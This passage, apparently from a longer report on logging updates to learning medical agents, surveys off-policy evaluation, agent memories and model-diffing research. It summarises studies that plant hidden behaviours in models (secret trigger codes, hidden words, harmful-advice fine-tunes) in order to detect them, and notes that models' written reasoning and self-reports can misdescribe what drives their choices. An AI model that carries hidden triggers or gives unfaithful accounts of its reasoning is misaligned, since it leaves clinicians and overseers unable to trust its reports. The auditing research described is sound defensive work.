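A doctor may also ask what would have happened under the other plan. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that answers such questions by simulating both courses of action. The method first turns the user's question into an alternative policy, which follows the user's suggestion for a while and then gradually returns to what the agent learned. A maker comparing two versions can skip this step because the old version already serves as the alternative policy.

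The researchers then translate the simulated states and results into concepts that people recognise. In medicine, a blood pressure of 58 might become "dangerously low pressure". This gives a list of expected events for each policy, and the explanation is the events that appear on only one list. For example, the new policy's list might be "pressure recovers within two hours, reduced blood flow to the fingers", and the old policy's list might be "pressure recovers within four hours, extra fluid in the lungs".

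The researchers offer a one-sided comparison, which lists only the events unique to the learned policy, and a two-sided one, which also lists those unique to the policy it is compared with. The two-sided version is better for a log. Clinicians reading the one-sided version would learn about the risk to the fingers but not that patients are now less likely to have fluid in their lungs. In another case, it could just as easily leave out a benefit that patients have lost.

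This method can miss rare harms. If the simulation follows only the most probable next state at each step, a complication that affects 5% of patients will never appear. The maker can avoid this by running the simulation many times and reporting how often each event occurs.

In a pilot survey, 82 people compared example explanations for an agent that had to cross a grid while avoiding traps and a monster. They tended to prefer more information to less. They also tended to prefer explanations of the whole policy to explanations of the next action, perhaps because the task was so simple that the best next move was usually obvious. The survey did not test whether the explanations helped people understand the agent.

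### Why "outcomes will improve" is often the weakest line

All these methods can describe what a policy does more reliably than how it will affect patients. The maker can run both versions on a case and compare the doses, but it can't observe what would have happened to a past patient at a dose the patient never received. It has to rely on *off-policy evaluation*, which uses records of patients treated under one policy to estimate how another would perform.

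One family of methods, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to match the new policy. Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, give the weight for one patient as

w = Π_t π(a_t|s_t) / μ(a_t|s_t)

where π is the new policy, μ is doctors' recorded practice, and the product runs over all the patient's decisions. Suppose doctors start a drug in a given state 25% of the time, and the new policy always starts it. A patient who got the drug counts four times (1 / 0.25), and one who didn't counts zero. With more decisions, fewer patients match throughout. If doctors choose the policy's action with a probability of 70% at each of six decisions, only 12% of patients receive any weight.

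A few heavily weighted patients can dominate the estimate. The *effective sample size*, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each patient's weight, measures how serious this is. Ten patients with equal weights count as ten, but two patients with weights of 9 and 1 count as only 1.2.

Matsson and colleagues evaluated several sepsis policies on a test set of 2,297 patients, with a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death. The table gives their average estimates over 50 random splits of the data. The survival column converts the reward into a percentage.

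| Policy | Estimated reward | Implied survival | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' recorded practice | 71.6 | 86% | 2,297 |
| Doctors' most common treatment in each state | 74.1 | 87% | 64.1 |
| One of their three most common treatments | 75.1 | 88% | 628.9 |
| Deep Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method | 89.3 | 95% | 1.7 |
| A treatment picked at random | 97.9 | 99% | 1.6 |

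By these estimates, choosing the dose at random is the best way to treat sepsis, which nobody would believe. A log entry reporting that the Q-learning policy raises estimated survival from 86% to 95% would have almost exactly as much evidence behind it. Policies that stay close to doctors' usual choices have more evidence behind them and much smaller estimated gains.

Newer policies can have the same problem. In Pei and colleagues' sepsis study, a language model proposes doses that doctors might give, and a separate model chooses among them by expected outcome. The policy's estimated reward was 0.214 higher than the clinicians', with a confidence interval from 0.091 to 0.300. But the researchers warn that multiplying weights over a whole stay can concentrate them on a few patients. They used a doubly robust estimate, which combines the weights with a model of outcomes. This can be steadier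 than weighting alone, but when few patients match, the result depends heavily on the outcome model.

A second method, fitted Q evaluation, which learns to predict outcomes under the new policy, also favoured it. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) advises treating such agreement as a diagnostic check, because the methods share assumptions. For example, both can be wrong if doctors based their decisions on something missing from the records.

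*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows how a statistically significant improvement can disappear. The study used records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea to learn which drugs to give to prevent further clots. Importance sampling was useless because its effective sample size was only about 94 patients (0.21%). Fitted Q evaluation gave an apparent improvement of 0.0101, with a p-value of 0.0002.

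But the reward depended mostly on disability three months later, and much of that depends on the stroke's initial severity. Rhee predicted each patient's outcome from information available before treatment and rewarded the policy only for the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. The estimated improvement fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291). The learning software's own estimates of its policies' value were even less reliable, at 5 to 131 times the fitted Q estimates, so a maker should never log them as a forecast of benefit.

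When an update changes the recommended dose for patients in a given state, records from the old version may not show how well the new dose works. If the old version always recommended the same dose in that state and clinicians always followed it, no patient in that state received the new dose. If clinicians sometimes overruled it, the only evidence comes from those cases, and they may have overruled it because the patients were unusual. Systems that choose partly at random, as Oralytics did, avoid this problem if the developers log the probabilities, but few hospitals would randomise insulin or vasopressors to get better records.

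The other difficulty arises when the maker changes the reward. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) points out that standard off-policy evaluation assumes a fixed reward, so comparing the scores of policies trained on different rewards makes little sense. If a maker halves the penalty for low blood pressure, the new policy's score may rise even if the policy treats every patient as before. The log should compare the old and new policies on the same clinical outcomes, such as deaths or kidney injuries.

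### An invented example: an insulin-dosing agent

In this invented example, a hospital uses a learning medical agent that recommends insulin doses for patients on its wards. The state includes the patient's glucose, kidney function, recent meals and previous doses, and the action is the next dose. After an update, the maker runs the old and new versions on 1,000 reference cases. The recommended dose differs in 62 of them.

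The maker trains a rule-based classifier on the changed cases and finds one main group, patients with poor kidney function and moderately raised glucose. Of the 60 such cases in the reference set, the new version gives a lower dose in 48 and the same dose in the other 12.

| | Dose changed | Dose unchanged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor kidney function and moderately raised glucose | 48 | 12 | 60 |
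| All other cases | 14 | 926 | 940 |
| Total | 62 | 938 | 1,000 |

The rule covers 48 of the 62 changes, or 77%. (The measures for DeltaXplainer's rules used "recall" for this figure and "coverage" for the share of all cases to which a rule applies, which here would be 6%.) Its precision is 48/60, or 80%. A clinician who relied on the rule would expect a lower dose for 12 patients whose dose hasn't changed, and would have no warning about the 14 changes outside the rule. Those 14 are few enough for the maker to list individually, and one large increase among them could matter more than the 48 reductions.

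The maker then has to look beyond the first dose. A lower dose at breakfast may leave glucose higher at lunch, and the agent may respond with a larger dose than the old version would have given. The reference cases can't show this, because the lunchtime readings in the records were taken after the old breakfast dose. The maker would have to simulate the rest of the day under both versions and state in the log that the later doses are simulated.

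A doctor may well approve of a lower insulin dose for patients with poor kidney function, since insulin stays in their bodies longer and the lower dose could prevent dangerously low glucose. But suppose the hospital has records of 300 comparable patients, only nine of whom received the lower dose, and none of the nine had dangerously low glucose. The true rate at the lower dose could still be as high as 28% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). If the rate at the old dose was 5%, doctors couldn't tell from these records whether the lower dose is safer.

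The maker could follow Yao and colleagues' sentence form and write: "For patients with poor kidney function and moderately raised glucose, the new version usually gives less insulin than the old one (48 of 60 reference cases). The effect on dangerously low glucose is unknown because only nine comparable past patients received the lower dose."

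## Describing changes in a language-model agent

The insulin agent's dosing rule exists only as numbers, so its maker has to run both versions to find out what changed. A language-model agent often keeps part of what it has learned as plain sentences in a memory, and its maker can compare two versions line by line. Other learning changes the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Nobody can read those directly, so the maker has to infer what changed from the model's answers or its internal calculations.

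*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey, adds that such agents may also rewrite their own prompts, tools and control code. Most of this is also text, so the maker can compare it in the same way as the memory. The agent produces the feedback it learns from, makes the update and evaluates the result without human labels. Unless the maker adds a review step, a change may affect advice before anyone has read the change.

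### What medical agents write down

*Agent Hospital* (Li, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated hospital in which language models play the patients, nurses and doctors. When a doctor agent treats a patient correctly, it adds the case to a case base. When it makes a mistake, it compares its decision with the right answer and writes a rule for avoiding the error. It then tries the same patient again using the rule, and keeps the rule only if the second attempt succeeds. For each later patient, the software retrieves similar cases and relevant rules and gives them to the model along with the patient's record.

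In one example, a 55-year-old has a painful, blistering rash. The retrieved rules include a reminder that shingles becomes more common with age and a warning an agent wrote after mistaking shingles for chickenpox. A clinician could read and criticise either rule.

The agent's accuracy on rheumatic heart disease rose from 9% to 82%, although its underlying model, GPT-3.5, stayed the same throughout. A version of the agent that used GPT-4o scored 92.2% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, compared with 88.2% for GPT-4o alone. This gain is much smaller, perhaps because some of what the agent learned was how the simulator describes each disease. The test for keeping a rule depends on knowing the right answer, which a real hospital may learn late or never.

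Several newer systems store shorter lessons. *MedEvoEval* (Zhang, 2026) tested an agent that keeps cards of the form "IF … THEN …" or "IF … AVOID …" and retrieves the three most relevant before each decision. The agent's diagnosis was fully correct in 9.2% of 500 simulated cases without memory, and in 34.2% on its third pass through the same cases with memory. On 200 new cases, memory raised the rate only from 26.0% to 29.5%, which could be due to chance, though the agent needed about one fewer step per case. A log entry reporting that accuracy had more than tripled would be true only for cases the agent had already seen.

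*Experience Makes Skillful* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SkeMex, a system that turns past cases into "skills". Each skill must have a clear trigger and concrete clinical steps. After every 30 cases, the system can write new skills or patch old ones. With the model DeepSeek-V3.2, SkeMex averaged 56.1% on a group of medical tests, compared with 48.2% for an agent with the same tools but no memory.

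*A Self-Evolving Agent for Longitudinal Personal Health Management* (2026) describes HealthJev, an agent in which a small separate model decides which lessons may enter memory. The paper reports an average gain of 13.3 percentage points across six tasks. HealthJev keeps a private memory for each user, separate from its shared safety rules and medical knowledge, so two people using the same product may need different logs. In another simulated hospital, *OpenHospital* (2026), diagnostic accuracy rose from 48.1% to 57.3% over 22 batches of training cases. All these gains come from simulations, test questions or existing data, not from treating patients.

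### Comparing two versions of a memory

The maker needs dated copies of an agent's memory to compare versions. *MediSkill-Evo* (2026) describes an agent that checks proposed lessons for problems such as leaked answers and weak support, then publishes the accepted ones together as the next snapshot. Each snapshot can have its own log entry. *EvoClinician* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites its prompt rules and memory after every graded case. The maker of such an agent could save every version but write only one log entry a day, because readers would soon stop reading entries written after every case.

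A comparison of the text alone can miss changes in which lessons the agent uses. SkeMex ranks skills by a weighted score:

score = 0.4 × similarity to the case + 0.4 × past usefulness + 0.2 × strength in memory

The last term declines over time unless the agent keeps using the skill successfully. Suppose the model receives the six skills with the highest scores, and two skills are close to sixth place. Skill A has a similarity of 0.8, a usefulness of 0.5 and a memory strength of 0.5, for a score of 0.62. Skill B has values of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, for a score of 0.58, so the model gets skill A. If skill B then does well in other cases and its usefulness rises to 0.8, its score becomes 0.66 and it replaces skill A. The agent's advice may change even though the text in its memory has not. The maker therefore has to save the scores as well as the text, and record which skills the model received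 for each patient.

Repeated rewriting can also damage an agent's memory. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles that it could already solve without memory. The model wrote lessons from the correct solutions and revised them after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only about 53% of the same puzzles. When it wrote lessons from all the same solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, so the damage came from the rewriting.

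The problem also affects more capable models. When an agent running on GPT-5.5 managed its own memory, its accuracy rose from 78% to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68% by step 400. One cause is that a rewrite can drop the conditions under which a lesson applies. In a medical memory, "give less insulin at night to patients with kidney disease" might become "give less insulin at night". This edit looks small in a line-by-line comparison, but the new instruction applies to far more patients.

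Agents that kept the original cases did about as well as those that kept condensed lessons, and often better. The original cases also serve as evidence for a log, because a reader can check whether they support the lesson drawn from them. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) reports that linking each lesson to the runs it came from reduces the harm memory does to an agent's performance. If the maker keeps these links, a log entry can cite the cases behind a new lesson.

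### Whether a lesson changes what the agent does

A lesson stored in an agent's memory may have no effect on its decisions. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* by tampering with the memories of four kinds of agent. They emptied full records of past cases, shuffled the steps or swapped in records from unrelated tasks. They also deleted or corrupted condensed lessons, or replaced them with irrelevant ones or meaningless symbols.

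Tampering with the full records usually made the agents much less successful, while tampering with the condensed lessons often made little difference. Larger models showed the same pattern. The success rate of ReasoningBank, an agent that has only condensed lessons, fell when the researchers removed the lessons but hardly changed when they replaced them with irrelevant text or symbols. The lessons therefore seemed to help for some reason other than their content.

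Deleting a lesson is therefore only half a test. Suppose a medical agent has written the lesson "If a patient over 50 has a painful, blistering rash, request a viral test before diagnosing chickenpox." The maker runs the agent on 100 matching cases and counts how often it requests the test. The table shows two possible sets of results.

| What the agent has in memory | Tests requested if the content matters | Tests requested if any lesson has the same effect |
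|---|---|---|
| The lesson | 85 | 85 |
| Nothing in its place | 62 | 62 |
| An unrelated lesson of the same length | 61 | 84 |

Deleting the lesson gives the same result in both columns, and only replacing it shows a difference. In the last column, the agent requests more tests whenever it has any lesson to read, so a log entry that attributes the extra tests to the advice about rashes would be wrong. The maker should repeat each run several times, since a language model's output is partly random. If two lessons give nearly the same advice, the maker should also remove them together, because either one may be enough to produce the behaviour.

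Zhao and colleagues measured success rates on tasks such as web navigation and question answering. These averages may understate the lessons' influence, because a lesson could correct some answers and make as many others wrong without changing the success rate. On two sets of difficult knowledge questions, the agents responded about as much to condensed lessons as to full records. Medical agents may respond differently, which is a reason to test each important lesson on the maker's own reference cases.

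### Comparing the answers of two models

When an update changes the weights, there is no text to compare, so the maker needs model diffing, which finds differences between the old and new models. The least demanding methods need only the two models' answers. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two such methods on 1,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots.

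In the first method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. Software groups similar differences, and a language model sums up each group in a sentence such as "the new version uses more tables". The second method passes all the answers through a separate reader model. A *sparse autoencoder*, a network that re-expresses that model's internal numbers as a long list of features, shows which features are active in each answer. Features that are active much more often for one version become candidate differences, and a language model describes them.

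The researchers then checked each sentence on 500 new prompts, using a language model as the judge:

frequency = prompts where the behaviour appears / all prompts

accuracy = prompts where the stated version shows it more / prompts where the behaviour appears

The two methods scored about equally on both measures. One test compared a model with a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both methods detected that the copy gave harmful advice. The sentence describing this scored 100% on accuracy but only 3.4% on frequency, or about 17 of the 500 prompts. Only the first method also detected that the copy's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 496.

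The first method's sentences were also easier to use. One sentence described a difference as the use of tables to organise information, whereas the second method described the same difference as the vertical bars and hyphens that draw the tables.

Neither method found the planted change in another model, which researchers had fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. Both instead detected side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and less detailed answers. Few of the prompts were likely to bring out the assumption, and even those rarely did. A medical agent with the same assumption might leave out questions that matter for men, and a general set of prompts could easily miss the problem. The maker should therefore write prompts about the patients and decisions it is most worried about, including pairs that differ only in one detail, such as the patient's sex or age.

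### Looking inside the model

Answers show only the words a model chose, but an update can make other words more likely without changing the choice. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for these smaller shifts. At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a score, its *logit*. The researchers run the original and fine-tuned models over ordinary web text and subtract one set of scores from the other:

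Δ(token) = score in the fine-tuned model − score in the original

Suppose a text reads "For the pain, take". The original model gives "paracetamol" a score of 4.0 and "ibuprofen" 1.0, and the fine-tuned model gives them 4.1 and 2.5. Both models would most likely write "paracetamol", but the score for "ibuprofen" has risen by 1.5. The method records the tokens whose scores rise most at each point in a text, then lists those that appear most often across all the texts. A second version groups tokens whose scores tend to rise together, in case the model has learned about several subjects.

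The method found more tokens related to the fine-tuning than an earlier method that uses activations, even when two-thirds of the training data was unrelated text. In models with many planted biases, it found tokens related to only about a third of the biases. Its output is a list of tokens, so somebody still has to work out what a token such as "ibuprofen" means for patients. One group of tokens consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, because the training documents had headings in capitals. The method also needs the full set of scores from both models, which an outside supplier may not provide.

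Other methods use *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes the earlier one. The researchers run the model before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 unrelated texts and average the difference in activations over the first few tokens. They translate this average difference into tokens. They also add it to the fine-tuned model's activations while it writes, which makes the model produce text much like its fine-tuning data. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking cakes began to write about cakes when someone asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

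The researchers tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models, including some trained on bad medical advice. They gave the results to an AI agent that tried to work out what each model had learned. Compared with agents that could only chat with the models, it was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. But the signal mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed unrelated text into the training data.

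A *crosscoder* gives a more detailed picture. It learns one list of features that can reconstruct the activations of both models. For each feature, researchers compare how strongly it contributes to each model:

R = strength in the original / (strength in the original + strength in the new model)

A value near 0.5 means the models share the feature, a value near 1 means it belongs mainly to the original model, and a value near 0 means it belongs mainly to the new one. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary crosscoders often miss small updates. A crosscoder can use only a few features at a time, and its overall reconstruction is better when those features represent common patterns rather than a rare one that the update changed.

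Their version reserves 80% of the list for features that the models don't share, and adds a penalty for failing to predict the difference between the two models' activations. It also trains on answers written by each model, because these are likely to show the update's effects. The researchers then strengthen or weaken a feature while the model writes, to see whether its behaviour changes as expected. The method found features that controlled the planted behaviour across ten test models, and performed about as well as the activation-difference method. Weakening a feature only partly removed the behaviour, and the test models were small (at most 9 billion weights). Someone has to name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, and may get the name wrong.

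*Natural-language autoencoders* describe a model's activations directly in sentences. One model writes the description, and a second model tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used the first model to describe the difference between the activations of an original model and a fine-tuned one.

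The researchers first checked whether the method could describe the result of adding and subtracting activations. For example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" should give "queen". At the most informative position in the text, the descriptions named the expected word 80% to 87% of the time. The researchers then tested the method on models that others had trained to hide a secret word, and the descriptions revealed the word for most of them. The method was less successful with models trained on harmful advice, where it did better than questioning the models but worse than the best diffing methods. It also described changes in the largest model less reliably, unless the maker retrained it for the updated version.

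### Planted changes and clinical training

None of these studies compared two versions of a clinical agent. Most used models with one deliberate change, such as a love of cats, a secret word or a set of false facts. The models trained on bad medical advice come closest to medicine, but their training data had a single theme. A real update might mix new guidelines, corrected discharge letters and thousands of ordinary conversations, and change the agent's advice slightly in many places.

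The activation-difference paper warns that models with such narrow training may be a poor guide to broader updates. Diff Mining works better on mixed data, but it has been tested only up to two parts unrelated text to one part fine-tuning data. If a maker runs one of these methods on a clinical update and finds nothing, the method may not be sensitive enough.

A maker can measure how sensitive its method for detecting changes is by planting a change. It could copy the update's training data, add a few hundred examples that recommend a slightly different dose of one drug, and train a second model on the result. If the method can't find the planted change, the maker shouldn't cite a lack of findings in the log as evidence that nothing else changed. The maker would have to keep the second model away from patients.

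### Asking the agent what it learned

It would be easier to ask the updated agent what has changed, but this worked poorly when Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They fine-tuned 4,760 copies of a model, each with a favourite topic that appeared only when the user's message began with a secret code. They then asked each copy what topic it had learned, and had another language model guess the topic from the reply. The guesses averaged 1.21 out of 5 for accuracy. Asking 20 ordinary questions raised the average only to 1.38.

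The researchers then trained an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that they could attach to any of the copies, so that a copy with the adapter attached would name its own topic. They trained it on 4,660 copies with the right answers. The average score on the 100 remaining copies was 4.76, and it was nearly as high when the secret code was of a kind not used in the adapter's training. In a second test, a new adapter learned to summarise news stories that the copies had trained on.

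The adapter for hidden topics was essentially useless for news stories, and vice versa. The results were also weaker for one model when fine-tuning had changed all its weights instead of a small added set. To use this method, a maker of medical AI would probably have to create thousands of versions of its model with known clinical changes, such as a lower threshold for ordering a scan, before it could trust the answer for a real update.

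Agents also give reasons for individual decisions. In Li and colleagues' shingles example, the agent listed the patient's symptoms, the laboratory results, similar past cases and the rules it had retrieved. It stated that the three similar cases had been diagnosed as shingles, but one was chickenpox. The list doesn't show that the rules affected the diagnosis. The laboratory had found the virus's DNA in the blisters, so the agent might well have made the same diagnosis with an empty memory.

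A model's written reasoning can also misdescribe how it reached an answer, as Turpin and colleagues found in 2023. Zhang and colleagues cite this finding in their study of faulty memories, and they see a similar risk in agents that both write their own lessons and judge whether those lessons are sound. The results of Zhao and colleagues add to the concern, because an agent could cite a condensed lesson even if it would have acted the same way had the lesson contained only symbols.

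These errors can feed back into the memory. SkeMex raises or lowers a skill's usefulness score partly according to whether the agent seems to have adopted the skill, which a language model judges from the record of the case. If the agent mentions a skill but doesn't depend on it, the skill may get credit for a success it didn't cause and appear more often in future. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* guards against this in its instructions for classifying an agent's behaviour, which state that an earlier mention alone doesn't show that the agent adopted something.

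The maker can still use the agent's account to decide what to test. If an agent reports that it now asks about kidney disease before recommending a painkiller, the maker can test the old and new versions on 50 cases of patients who need a painkiller and count how often each version asks. If the agent gives a lesson as its reason, the maker can replace that lesson and run the cases again. The maker should record the test results in the log entry and label any explanation that came from the agent.

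### When an outside supplier changes the model

A device maker that rents a language model from another company may not know that the model has changed, and the hospital is even less likely to know. Even when the supplier announces a new version, it may not describe the differences that matter. Kempf and colleagues compared the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview version from September 2025, and found several differences that had not been documented before. The share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with mathematical notation from 5.2% to 11.1%. The stable version was more conversational.

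These were not medical products, and the two versions had different names, so customers could at least tell them apart. But a change in format could matter in a hospital. If the maker's software looks for a dose in a sentence, it may miss one that the new model puts in a table. A patient may also find a table of treatment options harder to follow than a conversation.

Changing the model can have larger effects, even when the agent's written memory stays the same. Sun and colleagues built a set of skills with DeepSeek-V3.2 and then gave them to another model, Qwen3.6-Plus, without editing them, so a line-by-line comparison of the skills would have found no change. The score on one of the LiveClin medical tests, which includes images, rose from 61.6% to 74.6%, while the score on another test, LiveMedBench, fell from 58.0% to 54.0%.

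If the supplier alters a model without changing its name, the maker has to rely on its regular runs of the reference set, and a small set may miss a rare change. If a new behaviour appears in a share f of cases, the chance that none of n independent cases shows it is (1 − f)ⁿ. For a behaviour as rare as the harmful financial advice (3.4%), a set of 50 cases would miss it 18% of the time, and a set of 100 would miss it 3% of the time. To recognise the behaviour when it appears, the maker also has to know how much answers normally vary by chance, so it should collect several answers to each case while the old model is still available.

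A maker that can choose a fixed, dated version of the model should do so, and should ask the supplier to give notice before withdrawing it. If both versions are available for a few weeks, the maker can run its full comparison before any patient receives advice from the new one. Without notice, the log can give only a range of dates for the change. An entry might read: "The supplier's model changed between our checks on 2 and 9 March. The agent now recommends a same-day appointment for 14 of 100 reference patients whom it previously advised to wait. The supplier has not told us what it changed."

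## Establishing why the behaviour shifted

Suppose the vasopressin agent recommended the drug for 32% of patients in March and 50% in April, and the maker retrained it in between. The new training data could explain the increase, but so could sicker patients in April or a laboratory that began reporting lactate sooner. Timing alone can't show which was responsible, so the maker has to change one thing at a time and keep the rest constant.

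| Possible cause | What the maker compares |
|---|---|
| Different patients, same policy | The old version's advice for earlier and later patients |
| New training data | Models trained with and without the new records |
| Changed reward | Policies trained on the same records with the old and new rewards |
| Changed threshold | The same model's advice at both thresholds |
| Altered software or measurement | The same patients' data, as the old and new systems deliver it |
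| Chance in training | Several models trained by one recipe with different seeds |
| Feedback from earlier advice | Similar patients treated with and without the agent's advice |

The threshold test takes minutes because it needs no retraining. The reward and data tests need at least one new model each.

Causes can also combine. Suppose a release contains a retrained model and a lower alert threshold, and daily alerts rise from 100 to 160. The new threshold alone would give 120 alerts, and the new model alone 110. The separate effects add up to 30 extra alerts, and the other 30 appear only when both changes are present. The maker should report this combined effect instead of attributing all 60 extra alerts to one cause.

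### Patient mix and policy change

A recommendation rate depends on who the patients are and on what the policy does with them. Let p(s) be the share of patients in state s, and π(s) the share of those patients for whom the policy recommends the drug. The change in the overall rate is then

Σ [p_new(s) − p_old(s)] π_old(s) + Σ p_new(s) [π_new(s) − π_old(s)]

The first sum is the effect of the patient mix and the second is the effect of the policy. In the vasopressin example, with invented figures:

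| Patients | Share in March | Share in April | Old policy recommends | New policy recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe shock | 20% | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Moderate shock | 80% | 60% | 20% | 30% |

The old policy gives 32% on March's patients (0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20%) and would have given 44% on April's. The new policy gives 50% on April's. Sicker patients therefore account for 12 points of the 18-point rise, and the new policy accounts for the other six.

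The split depends on the order of the steps. If the maker runs the new policy on March's patients first, the rate rises from 32% to 40%, so the policy accounts for eight points and the patient mix for ten. The two orders give different figures because the policy changed only for moderate shock, which was less common in April. Running the old version on current patients is probably more useful to clinicians, since those are the patients they are treating, but the log should state which order the maker used.

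If the maker has saved a copy of the old version, it can run that copy on April's records and doesn't have to define groups. If the model is a treatment policy, some of the apparent change in patients may result from the new version's earlier advice. Comparing only the first decision for each patient avoids this.

Researchers have similar methods for explaining a fall in accuracy. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) separates the part due to a change in the patients from the part due to a change in how their data relates to the outcome, and measures the second part on the kinds of patients seen in both periods. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) traces each part to particular variables. In its hospital readmission example, a new protocol for patients with certain diagnoses could change their risk without changing that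 of other patients.

### Changes in software and measurement

A model's results can also shift because its data comes through a different system. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) studied a model that predicts infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that spreads in hospitals. The model stayed the same throughout the study, but its AUC fell from 0.778 on 2019–20 records from a research database to 0.767 on live hospital data in 2020–21.

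It would have been natural to blame the pandemic. But the researchers later extracted the 2020–21 records again, this time from the research database, and the model scored 0.783. They could then split the loss by adding and subtracting that middle figure:

0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767)

0.011 = −0.005 + 0.016

The model's performance on this measure did not worsen with time, and the live data feed accounted for the whole loss. These differences are all small enough to be due to chance. On a second measure, the Brier score, which assesses the accuracy of the predicted probabilities, most of the deterioration came with time. Because the cause can differ by measure, the log should state which measure each cause applies to.

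The researchers looked for the fault in the feed by replacing one group of live inputs at a time with the database's version. Replacing the medication history raised the AUC from 0.769 to 0.787 in the first half of the study, more than replacing any other group did. They also found 46 hospital stays for which the two feeds gave very different risk scores. In 41 of these stays, the live system had failed to run on many days.

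Staff can change the data a model receives without changing any software. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) describes changes in when staff record information and what they record. If doctors begin to order lactate tests for everyone instead of only the sickest patients, a model that uses the order itself as a warning sign will produce different scores even though the patients are the same.

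Even moving a model to another computer can alter it. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes a Scottish model whose developers could not take the trained version out of the secure environment where they had built it, so they rebuilt it elsewhere. They matched every input exactly but could not match the training, because the computers, software package versions and split of the data differed. They then checked that overall performance was similar, which would not rule out changes in individual patients' predictions.

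### Feedback from the agent's own advice

The agent's earlier advice is the hardest cause to isolate, because its effects reach the new version as ordinary patient data. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example about ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model predicts that a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant has a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO only when the predicted chance is above 10%, so such patients go without it and die. The maker retrains the model on their records, and it now predicts a 0% chance for similar patients.

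A deletion test would correctly show that the new records caused the change. But a log entry stating that "recent outcomes for these patients are worse" would omit that the old version helped make them worse. Accuracy figures would not reveal this either, because the forecast of 0% comes true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyses this situation, in which a model stays accurate while its use does harm.

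A model's success can also distort its retraining. If a septic shock model prompts doctors to treat patients early and their blood pressure never falls, the records show high-risk patients who stayed well. A model retrained on these records may learn that the warning signs are harmless. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* describes this as updating away useful signals, and lists separating such effects from real changes in patients as an unsolved problem.

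Balcarcel and colleagues recommend trials that randomly assign some units or hospitals to use the model and others to go without it. These trials are slow and expensive. A cheaper first step is to record whether clinicians saw the advice and whether they followed it. Without this information, the maker can't tell which of the new records the old version may have influenced.

### Retraining without part of the data

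Once the maker has ruled out other causes, it can ask which training records produced the change. The direct test is to remove the suspected records, retrain the model, and see whether the change disappears. Testing every record this way is infeasible. *LoRIF* (2026) describes an experiment that removed 50 examples, one at a time, from the training data of a small language model. The researchers repeated everything with 50 random seeds to average out chance, which took 50 × (1 + 50) = 2,550 training runs.

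Removing a whole batch takes less computation and is usually more informative. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on web text and four kinds of arithmetic material, then tested them on 200 problems. They continued training from a point where the model was just starting to solve the problems, leaving out one kind of material. As a control, they removed the same number of blocks of text at random. They ran each version with three seeds.

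| Material removed | Problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Simple arithmetic facts | 126 |
| Computer code | 139 |
| Descriptions in words | 144 |

Removing random text is a *placebo control*, a change that resembles the suspected cause but lacks the element being tested. Without it, someone might blame the missing code for the failure to reach 200, even though the random removal did nearly as much damage. Removing the worked examples had a large effect, but they were in the same format as the test problems, so part of what the model lost may have been the format.

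### Estimating influence without retraining

Researchers have several methods for predicting the effect of removing training records. *Datamodels* still need many training runs, because researchers train models on random subsets of the data and then fit a regression that predicts each model's output based on the records in its subset. TRAK approximates the trained model with a linear one and needs only a few runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it as an alternative of similar quality that needs much less computation.

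*Influence functions* need only one trained model. The influence of training record z on the model's error for patient x is

∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the error, and its gradient ∇L(z) gives the direction in which record z pushes the model's parameters. The score is large if that direction also matters for patient x. H describes how the error curves around the finished model, and corrects for how easily the parameters move in each direction. The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the error, which rarely happens with neural networks, and H is too large to compute exactly.

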